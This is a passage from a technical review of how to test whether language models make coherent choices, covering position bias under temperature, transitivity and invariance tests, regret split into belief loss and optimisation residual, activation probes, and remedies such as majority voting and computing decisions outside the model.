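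Continuity is even easier to misjudge from single answers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test it by offering a model either 20 dollars for certain or a lottery that pays 30 dollars with probability $p$ and 10 dollars otherwise. As $p$ rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, a coherent chooser should switch to the lottery once and stay with it. They use greedy decoding, so no random draw can disturb the pattern. A model that samples its answers might be evenly split at $p = 50\%$, with its log-odds of taking the lottery rising by 0.5 at each step. Its preferences would satisfy continuity, but only 14% of single passes through the 21 questions would show one clean switch. With repeated runs, the tester can instead check that the frequency of taking the lottery crosses one half only once.

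Invariance requires the model to choose a given option at the same rate regardless of how the prompt orders or labels the options. Testing this requires asking every question in both orders. In this test, temperature can mislead in the opposite direction.

### Why a lower temperature can worsen a measured position bias

Suppose a prompt labels supporting the student A and holding back B, and A's logit is higher by 1.5. After the tester swaps the two, A means holding back, and its logit is still higher, by 0.5. Buchanan and Foster separate preference from position by comparing the two gaps. If $\Delta u$ is the logit of A minus the logit of B in the original order, and $\Delta u'$ is the same quantity after the swap, then

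$$\text{preference}=\tfrac12(\Delta u-\Delta u')=0.5,\qquad \text{position}=\tfrac12(\Delta u+\Delta u')=1.0.$$

The model favours support by 0.5 and the first option by 1.0. The table shows how often it would recommend support.

| Temperature | Support listed first | Support listed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 44% | 24 points |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 44 points |
| 0.5 | 95% | 27% | 68 points |
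| towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The logits are the same in every row. Temperature divides the position and preference parts of the logits by the same number, so position always outweighs preference by two to one. Random sampling partly hides this at high temperatures, but at temperature zero the order of the options determines the answer.

If the model favoured support by 2 instead of 0.5, the preference would outweigh the position bias. The difference between the two orders would be 22 points at temperature 1 and would disappear as the temperature approached zero. A low temperature therefore exaggerates position bias in close decisions and hides it in clear ones.

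Identical options are the extreme case, because no preference competes with the bias. Buchanan and Foster describe the same portfolio under both labels and compute

$$R=1-\frac{|P_A-P_B|}{P_A+P_B}=\frac{2}{1+e^{|g|/\tau}},$$

where $g$ is the logit gap between the labels and $\tau$ the temperature. They call this reflexivity, and a score of 1 means no bias. A gap of 1 gives a score of 0.76 at temperature 2, 0.54 at temperature 1 and 0.01 at temperature 0.2. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature.

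The bias varies with the options and the wording of the prompt, so a tester can't estimate it once and subtract it everywhere. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by an average of 0.30 on one set of portfolio questions and the second by 0.97 on another. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.09 for identical portfolios with the main prompt and 0.72 when Buchanan and Foster laid out the same information more compactly.

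### Portfolio choices by twelve models

Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by its expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%), and had twelve models answer with a single letter at temperature 1. They read the open-weight models' logits once per prompt, ran each prompt 20 to 50 times on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, and used token probabilities from a single query for Google's Gemini.

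| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Added inferior option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
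| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

All twelve models also scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity, but neither test is demanding. To pass the monotonicity test, a model only had to choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk more often than the worse one. The continuity test started with one portfolio that the model ranked above a reference portfolio and another that it ranked below. The model passed if its preference crossed the reference somewhere on the path between them, which is hard to avoid. Andrews points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options.

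The transitivity scores are more informative. Buchanan and Foster scored only triples in which the first two choices pointed the same way (A over B and B over C, for example), so choosing at random would score 0.5. The few cycles in the open-weight models are real, since reading logits involves no sampling. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, but its preferences were estimated from 50 runs per pair, 25 in each order. With that many runs, a model that prefers one portfolio 55% of the time would appear to prefer the other about 24% of the time. Haiku's cycles may therefore be mostly noise in close comparisons.

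Sampling noise can't explain the position bias. With 20 runs, an unbiased model would score about 0.82 on identical portfolios rather than 1, because its choices would rarely split exactly ten and ten. The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.072 or less.

This position bias also affects some choices between different portfolios, as Buchanan and Foster report in their appendix. For the seven open-weight models, they counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility. Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias has no economic consequence, because either letter leads to the same portfolio. That is true only when the portfolios are identical. When they differ but have equal estimated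 utility, choosing by position leaves the model no worse off by its own preferences. In the 14% of trade-off pairs where the model picked the same position twice, position sometimes overrode a real preference.

The last column of the table concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals on return and risk, and checked whether this changed the odds of choosing one original over the other. If $D$ is the change in log-odds, the score is $2/(1+e^{|D|})$. Gemma 4 31B's average score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

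Repeated sampling lowers these scores even when a model's odds of choosing each option stay constant. With 50 runs of each menu, such a model would score about 0.82 if it split its choices 73 to 27, and about 0.67 if it split them 95 to 5. GPT-4o's 0.301 is well below both figures, but sampling noise could account for much of GPT-4o mini's shortfall.

The score also depends on how widely a model spaces its logits. Dividing $D$ by the scale $\kappa$ that Buchanan and Foster estimated for each model converts the shift into percentage points of expected return. The inferior option moved Gemma 4's relative valuation by roughly 1.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by roughly 4.2, even though Llama 3.1 8B had the best score. Buchanan and Foster note that models with a strong position bias also tend to react strongly to the added option, and suggest a common cause. Part of this pattern may arise because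 a larger $\kappa$ lowers both scores.

Expected-utility theory requires that adding an inferior third option never reverse the preference between the original two. The odds of choosing one original over the other must stay constant only if the model also chooses by a softmax over fixed utilities. Buchanan and Foster find that the strength of preference changes more than its direction, and that the instability is visible in choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. But for a user who takes one sampled answer, a change in odds still changes the chance of getting the worse portfolio.

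### Transitivity in gambles and moral judgements

Earlier work had already found few cycles in choices between gambles. In February 2025, Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of gambles from experiments with people. In one set, the options ran from a 7/24 chance of 5 dollars to an 11/24 chance of 4 dollars. Each set contained five gambles. The models saw every pair in both orders and in six formats, with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 one-token answers. Song and colleagues do not report the temperature. (One seed appears twice in their list of ten, so there may have been only nine distinct runs.)

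Song and colleagues allowed for noise by computing Bayes factors, each the probability of the observed answers under a transitive model divided by their probability under a model that permits cycles. Two transitive models, ten language models, five sets and six formats gave 600 Bayes factors. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation and found 11, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Some would probably occur by chance in 600 tests, but seven in one language model are less likely to be due to chance.

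The low count is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before testing. Pooling can make a strong position bias look like an even split, as with Gemma's choices in Foster's game, and even splits on every pair satisfy both transitive models.

Wasson and colleagues kept the orders separate and found many more violations. Between January and April 2026 they queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. Each question describes two wrongs, such as a student copying answers in an exam and a boy throwing rocks at cows, and asks which is worse. Each set of questions covers all 21 pairs of seven wrongs, one for each of seven moral principles. Six sets, two orders and five models gave 60 collections of choice probabilities to test. They read these probabilities from the first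 token at temperature 1, without repeated sampling.

| Standard | Collections that satisfy it | GPT-5.2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
| Mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

Since the probabilities come straight from the model, sampling noise can't have caused the failures, but the failures may still be small. Seven options form 35 triples, and a single cycle fails the whole collection, even if the cycle depends on one probability being 0.49 instead of 0.51. If triples passed independently at a rate of 98.6%, only about 61% of collections would pass. Triples share pairs, so they are not independent, but the comparison shows that 36 of 60 collections passing is compatible with the high scores on portfolios.

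The effect of order is harder to excuse. Each model answered each set of wrongs in both orders, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, changing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least serious in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results stayed the same for only three of the six sets.

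After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve collections, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings the model had produced. Gemini's average satisfied the mixture model, although none of its twelve collections did.

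Averaging can also create violations. Take three options $x$, $y$ and $z$, and list the probabilities of choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $x$ over $z$. The lists (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0) each fit a single ranking. Their average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), is a cycle in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$. Llama 4's averaged choices contained cycles in 11 of the 35 triples, compared with about nine expected from random majorities. A tester should average repeated runs of one prompt to reduce noise, but test each prompt and order separately before combining them.

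### The four axioms in reasoning models

All the results so far come from models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the choice changed or the model declined to compare the options. The transitivity questions included moral ones, such as whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life or to stay silent while someone dies. Reasoning models satisfied the axioms consistently more often than the others, across several model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning are a poor basis for studies of economic behaviour because they often fail these basic requirements.

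Greedy decoding rules out random draws as the cause of the violations. But it also makes position bias look worst where the options are close, as shown above. Some of the completeness failures may therefore reflect a slight bias towards one position, which would change the answer only some of the time at temperature 1.

Passing the tests can also be weak evidence of coherent preferences. The continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. One independence question compared a 67% chance of 30 dollars with a 67% chance of 20, with 10 dollars otherwise in both cases. A model that can compare 30 with 20 will pass, even if it would violate independence in the Allais problem. The prompts also allowed "Indifferent" as an answer. In a printed example, Qwen3 8B went back and forth between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow, then answered "Indifferent".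 Under the axioms as usually stated, a model that answered "Indifferent" to everything would satisfy both completeness and transitivity.

Reasoning may not help with position bias. Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The average advantage of the first option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and also rose for two other models. For Qwen 3 8B, it changed sign and grew in magnitude. The models' sensitivity to the portfolios also rose, but by less. This fits Foster's finding that models which reasoned first still chose the first-listed action when the payoffs favoured neither. It doesn't contradict Tak and colleagues, because asking a small model to explain itself is different from using one trained to reason.

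### Exact tests on a finite set of choices

Andrews proposes tests that a set of choices passes if and only if some utility function could have produced it. In one test, which uses budgets, suppose a model has 12 dollars to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs 1 dollar and coffee costs 2, it buys 2 teas and 5 coffees. When the prices are swapped, it buys 5 teas and 2 coffees. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 9 dollars, so each basket appears better than the other. No utility function that always values having more can produce both choices.

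The Critical Cost Efficiency Index measures the size of such a violation. The tester counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of the budget, and the index is the largest $e$ for which the contradiction disappears. In the example it is 9/12, or 0.75, and choices without a violation score 1. The index is useful for a model that samples its answers, because small random changes in the baskets usually lower the score only slightly.

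Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in four settings. The average index was above 0.997 in each setting, higher than for people in similar experiments. Random variation could easily explain such a small shortfall. Andrews cautions that the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a richer test might reveal more violations.

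He also describes a test of whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain a model's investments across different states of the world. Unlike the other axiom tests, it would cover the link between beliefs and preferences. As of August 2026, nobody appeared to have run it on a language model.

### Whether coherence grows with capability

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) made the best-known claim about preference coherence. The researchers gave models forced choices across many kinds of scenario and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. They reported that the fit improved as models became more capable, and concluded that value systems emerge in them without anyone designing them. They also proposed a research programme for measuring and controlling those values.

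Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this claim in *Incoherent Values?* by systematically varying the forced choices, which can expose contradictions that a good overall fit hides. For example, a model that would give up a benefit to save ten lives should also give it up to save twenty. They conclude that the earlier work may have overstated how coherent the models are. Like Tak and colleagues, they found less incoherence when models had time to reason. Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested.

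Both findings can be true, because a utility function can predict most of a model's choices even if the model contradicts itself on particular variations, just as the averages in the moral study hid the disagreement between orders. To show that a contradiction on one variation is more than noise, a tester has to ask both questions repeatedly. If a model gives up the benefit in 80% of runs whether the number of lives is ten or twenty, asking each question once will show it giving up the benefit for ten lives but not for twenty 16% of the time.

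The other experiments only partly support the idea that coherence grows with capability. GPT-5.2 was the most orderly of the five models in the moral study, and reasoning seems to help with the axioms, but invariance shows no such trend. Gemma 4 31B is larger and newer than Gemma 2 9B but had a much stronger position bias, and Llama 3.1 70B had a stronger bias than Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model often separates its options more sharply, which makes any position bias more visible at a fixed temperature.

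## Locating the error in the belief or in the decision

If a model withholds support from a student whose true risk of dropping out is 0.30, it may have estimated the risk wrongly or misapplied the payoffs. Comparing the action with the stated belief can reveal a contradiction, but it doesn't show how much each mistake lowers expected utility. To measure that, the tester needs to know the true probability as well as the payoffs.

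### Splitting regret in two

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use problems of this kind to divide regret into two parts. (This is a different group from the one that measured risk attitudes.) Write $p^*$ for the true probability, $\hat p$ for the probability the model reports, and $L(a,p)$ for the expected loss of action $a$ at probability $p$. Three actions matter: the model's own action $\hat a$, the best action $a^*$ at the true probability, and the best response $b$ to the reported probability. Total regret compares the first two:

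$$R_{\text{total}}=L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*).$$

Subtracting and adding $L(b,p^*)$ gives

$$R_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{L(b,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(b,p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

Belief loss is what the model would lose by acting on its report. It can't be negative, because no action beats $a^*$ at the true probability. The optimisation residual is the further loss from choosing an action other than the best response to the report, and it can have either sign.

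Suppose acting needlessly incurs a loss of 1 and failing to act when needed incurs a loss of 4, so the decision threshold is 0.2. At a true probability of 0.30, the expected loss is 0.7 from acting and 1.2 from holding back. Holding back therefore increases the expected loss by 0.5.

| Reported probability | Action | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
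| 0.30 | Hold back | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | Hold back | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | Act | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A report of 0.90 would have no belief loss here because it is on the right side of the threshold, even though it is far less accurate than a report of 0.15. Testers need to test several thresholds to catch errors like that.

In the last row, the model chooses the right action even though its reported probability implies the other one. If it applied the costs correctly, it acted on a probability of at least 0.2, not the reported 0.15. But random sampling could produce the same choice. With only two actions, a model whose best response is wrong chooses the right action whenever it departs from that response. A model that believed 0.15 and departed from its best response in 10% of runs would have an average residual of −0.05. A tester has to repeat the decision to tell whether the model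 acted on a better belief than it reported or chose correctly by chance.

Noise in the stated belief can also create a negative residual. Suppose a model always acts, which is the correct choice, but its stated beliefs vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 16% of them fall below 0.2, which produces an average belief loss of 0.08 and a residual of −0.08. Averaging five reports before applying the formula brings both within 0.01 of zero. Positive and negative residuals can cancel across cases, so a tester should report how often the action matches the stated belief as well as the average residual.

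### Problems with a known answer

For their benchmark, Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with a yes/no outcome and zero, one, three or five yes/no features. The chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present. For each possible number of features present, the table held 50 cases, and the share with positive outcomes exactly matched the true probability, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.98. The models estimated the probability of a positive outcome for a new case and, in separate prompts, chose an action at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Sun and colleagues averaged the reported beliefs over five orderings of the table.

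With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had no regret at any threshold. Neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. The next table shows regret with more features, divided by the largest loss a wrong action could cause, so the 0.5 in the example above would become 0.125.

| Model and reasoning effort | Belief loss, 3 features | Residual, 3 features | Belief loss, 5 features | Residual, 5 features |
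|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.043 |

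A model that knew every probability but ignored the costs, acting whenever the probability exceeded one half, would have a residual of about 0.040. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning did no better than that, and GPT-5.5 without reasoning was about halfway between that and perfect use of the costs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the costs well in both settings, so not every model needs long reasoning to use them well.

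With reasoning, most of the regret on the harder problems was belief loss. Much of this loss may reflect a reasonable difference in method. The prompt never told the models that only the number of features present mattered, so a model could instead look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. When two of five features are present, there are ten possible combinations, so only about five of the 50 relevant cases match exactly. The share of positive outcomes among five cases is a rough estimate, so this method can produce belief loss even when the model reads the table correctly.

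Sun and colleagues recalculated the results using the exact-match share as the right answer. Average regret fell by 18% with three features and 25% with five. For GPT-5.5 at medium effort, total regret with five features fell from 0.021 to about zero, so nearly all its apparent error came from how the right answer had been defined. Gemini 3.5 Flash's negative residual roughly doubled, to about −0.020, which suggests that its actions reflected the data better than its reported probabilities did.

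### Handing the model its own probabilities

A positive residual is also ambiguous, because the model may have misapplied the costs or formed a different belief when it made the decision. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in three ways and counted how often its action was the best response to its reported probability.

| How the model made the decision | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
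|---|---|---|
| In a separate conversation, from the data | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| After its own report, with the data | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| From the reported probability alone | 87.7% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 reasoned, its few mismatches almost vanished once it was given the probability, so they probably came from using a different belief. When it didn't reason, being given the probability barely helped. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that ignored the costs would match about 78% of the time if the probabilities were spread evenly. Sun and colleagues allow that the model may not have fully adopted the number it was given, but difficulty with the costs is the simpler explanation.

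The mismatches look more like systematic incoherence than random slips. As the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a coherent model should switch once from acting to holding back. If 13% of decisions were independent slips, only about 40% of the nine-decision sequences would show a single switch. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 produced a single switch in 82% to 90% of them, depending on the number of features. It therefore seems to have usually switched once, but at the wrong threshold. Slips clustered near the switch would disturb this pattern less, so noise may still account for some of the mismatch.

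### Newer models and the form of the question

Belief loss can also come from how the tester asks for the probability. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, tested GPT-6 Luna through an OpenAI service that returns a probability for each possible answer. The questions stated all the relevant counts, such as 12 red tokens in a bag of 20, which makes the chance of drawing red 0.6. Decisions made by applying thresholds to the returned probabilities were wrong 0.1% of the time with yes/no questions and 16.5% of the time with multiple-choice questions. Giving every option the same probability would have produced 13.9% wrong decisions. A tester who used only the multiple-choice form would conclude that GPT-6 Luna cannot work out simple probabilities, although its yes/no answers show that it can.

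Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models on a harder inference. Each problem contained six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt explained how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so every problem had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right when the reports were independent. This follows from a test in which the researchers told them to count only the first report from each source. Both models obeyed in all 744 problems, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, which is all the error that the rule itself produces.

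Here the belief error came from the instruction. If all six reports agree and the fact had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, the right probability is 0.976, but the rule gives 0.775. A model that followed the rule would have belief loss at any threshold between those numbers, even though it had reasoned correctly before the instruction. GPT-6 Luna was less accurate to begin with. The same instruction reduced its average squared error by 0.014, so its original answers must have had a typical error of at least 0.12. These results cover only stated probabilities and do not show how well the newest models turn beliefs into actions.

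### Reading beliefs from inside the network

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* estimates the model's belief from its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of asking the model to state it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b moved through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step and answered at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from activations, to recover the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open.

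They also had to estimate what the model valued. They assigned a value $g$ to each state and chose the values that best predicted the model's moves, on the assumption that it moved by a softmax over the value of the next state. If $q$ is the decoded belief about the current state and $T(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap is

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,[g(T(s,a'))]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\,[g(T(s,\hat a))].$$

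In the paper's worked example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. An agent that learned its exact state first could expect 5.34. The additional 1.39 above the value of moving up reflects the agent's uncertainty about its state, so it doesn't count as an error in choosing an action given its beliefs.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model moved immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The decoded belief became less certain with reasoning, as its entropy (a measure of spread) rose from 1.49 to 2.09. Taken at face value, these results mean that reasoning improved how the model used its belief without sharpening the belief.

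The probes make the second half of that result doubtful. They correctly decoded the agent's exact position in 34.8% of new cases before reasoning and only 13.1% after, although the position was in the prompt throughout. The last words of the reasoning probably concern the chosen move more than the position, so the probes may have had less information about the position to decode. As noted earlier, the uncertainty in the model's direct reports fell slightly during reasoning.

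The fall in the gap is also less certain than it looks. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four directions would predict 25%. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so they measured the two gaps on different scales. Halving every value would halve the gap without changing any move. Measured regret also tends to be lower when the fitted values predict the moves better.

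A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that beliefs decoded from activations were more accurate than the models' own reports, and that acting optimally on them would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Some of that advantage may come from the decoder, which is trained on the true answers. In the grid, pushing the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. By contrast, adding one sentence to the model's reasoning, stating that its second-favourite move was correct, changed its preferred move in 62.5% of cases when the model was nearly certain and in every case when it was least certain.

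### Reasoning and longer tasks

In other experiments, reasoning also helped models act on what they know. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. The reasoning models came closer to maximising expected payoff and were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models used an external tool when a task required one. For the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, the share of cases in which it recognised the need but failed to use the tool was 42.6 percentage points higher than the share in which the reverse happened. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

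In long tasks, a model can describe a situation correctly and still handle it badly. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models order stock for an importer over 26 simulated weeks with hidden problems such as port congestion. The models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week the problem began. Deb and Krishnan scored costs on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a strong statistical policy given the same information as the model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23.

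Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie mainly in action. That is plausible for GPT-5.4, which often named a spike in freight prices but, in 87% of the simulations with a spike, never locked in a rate. But naming a problem is a much weaker test of belief than stating a probability. If a model recognises congestion but expects it to clear in one week instead of eight, its belief is wrong, and this method would count the resulting bad order as a failure to act. The reference policy also had the true probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a verbal description. Each model ran each simulation once, so run-to-run noise in the individual scores is unknown.

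In laboratory planning, the models' choices did follow their beliefs. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five models choose batches of experiments. Another model read their reasoning and estimated which options they thought best, and these estimates correlated at 0.76 with their choices. Some of this agreement is built in, because reasoning that leads up to a choice will resemble it. The models said they intended to explore in 92% of their reasoning texts, yet kept choosing experiments close to ones already in the prompt. Removing the history of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration. Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence, because the models tried to explore but were poor at finding informative experiments. Comparing stated beliefs with actions would not detect that failure.

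## Reducing decision noise and incoherence

The available remedies for decision noise and systematic incoherence remove different errors:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature, majority vote | Variation in the action | A usual action that is wrong |
| Averaging belief reports | Variation in the stated belief | A biased belief, misapplied payoffs |
| Calculating the decision outside the model | Misapplied payoffs | Errors in the belief and the utilities |
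| Fine-tuning on the model's own beliefs | Much of the misapplication and of the shift in belief when payoffs appear | Inaccurate forecasts |
| Reinforcement learning | Errors in whatever it rewards | Often, errors in the rest |

### Voting and lower temperature

Suppose a model picks the better of two actions with probability $q$, independently on each run. The majority of an odd number $n$ of runs is then right with probability

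$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

The table applies this to the student's case, where each wrong action has a regret of 230.

| Runs | Right action when $q=0.75$ | Expected regret | Right action when $q=0.40$ | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 58 | 40% | 138 |
| 5 | 90% | 24 | 32% | 157 |
| 25 | 99.7% | 1 | 15% | 195 |

For a model that answers with a single token, taking the majority vote of five samples has about the same effect as halving the temperature, which would raise a 75% chance of choosing an option to 90% and lower a 40% chance to 31%. Voting takes five times as many calls, but it also works on services that don't let users set the temperature.

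*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) studies models that stand in for individual voters. It proves that more runs drive the error towards zero if each run errs independently with probability below one half. The errors in its own setting were systematic, so more runs could not remove them.

With more than two options, voting returns the most common answer, so a wrong answer can win without a majority. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a question that a model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one it gets right 60% of the time can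 gain up to 40.

Agreement between runs did not reliably indicate whether the vote was right. On the questions where each model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Reasoning changes how well voting corrects errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on the science questions, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Voting is less likely to discard a wrong answer that keeps recurring. But reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The increase in matching errors can't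 matter in the student's case, because with only two actions the wrong answers always match.

### Averaging the belief

Averaging repeated reports makes the stated belief vary less, provided the model reasons afresh before each report. In the earlier example, the student's reported risk had a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging five reports reduces the chance of falling below the threshold from 28% to about 10%.

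Averaging a model's beliefs can lead to a different action than voting on the actions they imply. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.05 in 60% of runs and 0.40 in the rest, and always chooses the best response to its report. A vote over many runs will select HOLD. The average belief is 0.19, at which support has an expected cost of 81 and HOLD has an expected cost of 190. If the runs are noisy estimates of one probability and their average is about right, following the vote raises the expected cost by 109, because the vote ignores how far each report is from the threshold.

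An average probability of 0.30 does not help a model that wrongly withholds support at 0.30. Giving the model this average may not help either. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 misapplied the costs about as often when it was given only its own reported probability. A program that compares the average with the threshold would avoid this mistake.

### Calculating the decision outside the model

When someone has stated the payoffs, one line of code outside the model can calculate the best response to the model's reported belief. The tester can also elicit that belief before mentioning any payoffs, so the payoffs can't distort it. Calculating the action outside the model makes the whole system more coherent but doesn't change the model itself.

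Without stated payoffs the system has to obtain utilities as well. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, divided the work into four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that matter to the user's goal, such as the weather or the price of avocados, with a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software turns the ratings into probabilities, treating the factors as independent.
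3. Software draws possible futures from these probabilities and pairs them with actions. The model ranks small batches of the pairs by how well they serve the goal, and a statistical model turns the rankings into utilities.
4. Software averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $e^{u_i}/(e^{u_i}+e^{u_j})$. This is a softmax over two utilities, so the method treats the model's rankings as noisy and averages over many of them.

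Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 decisions about which fruit to plant and 120 about which share to buy. With GPT-4, the method chose the best option in 73.3% of the fruit decisions and 64.2% of the share decisions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose it in 33.3% and 35.0% when answering directly. When there were many options, simpler methods, including majority voting, often did worse than random guessing, which suggests that GPT-4's errors were largely systematic.

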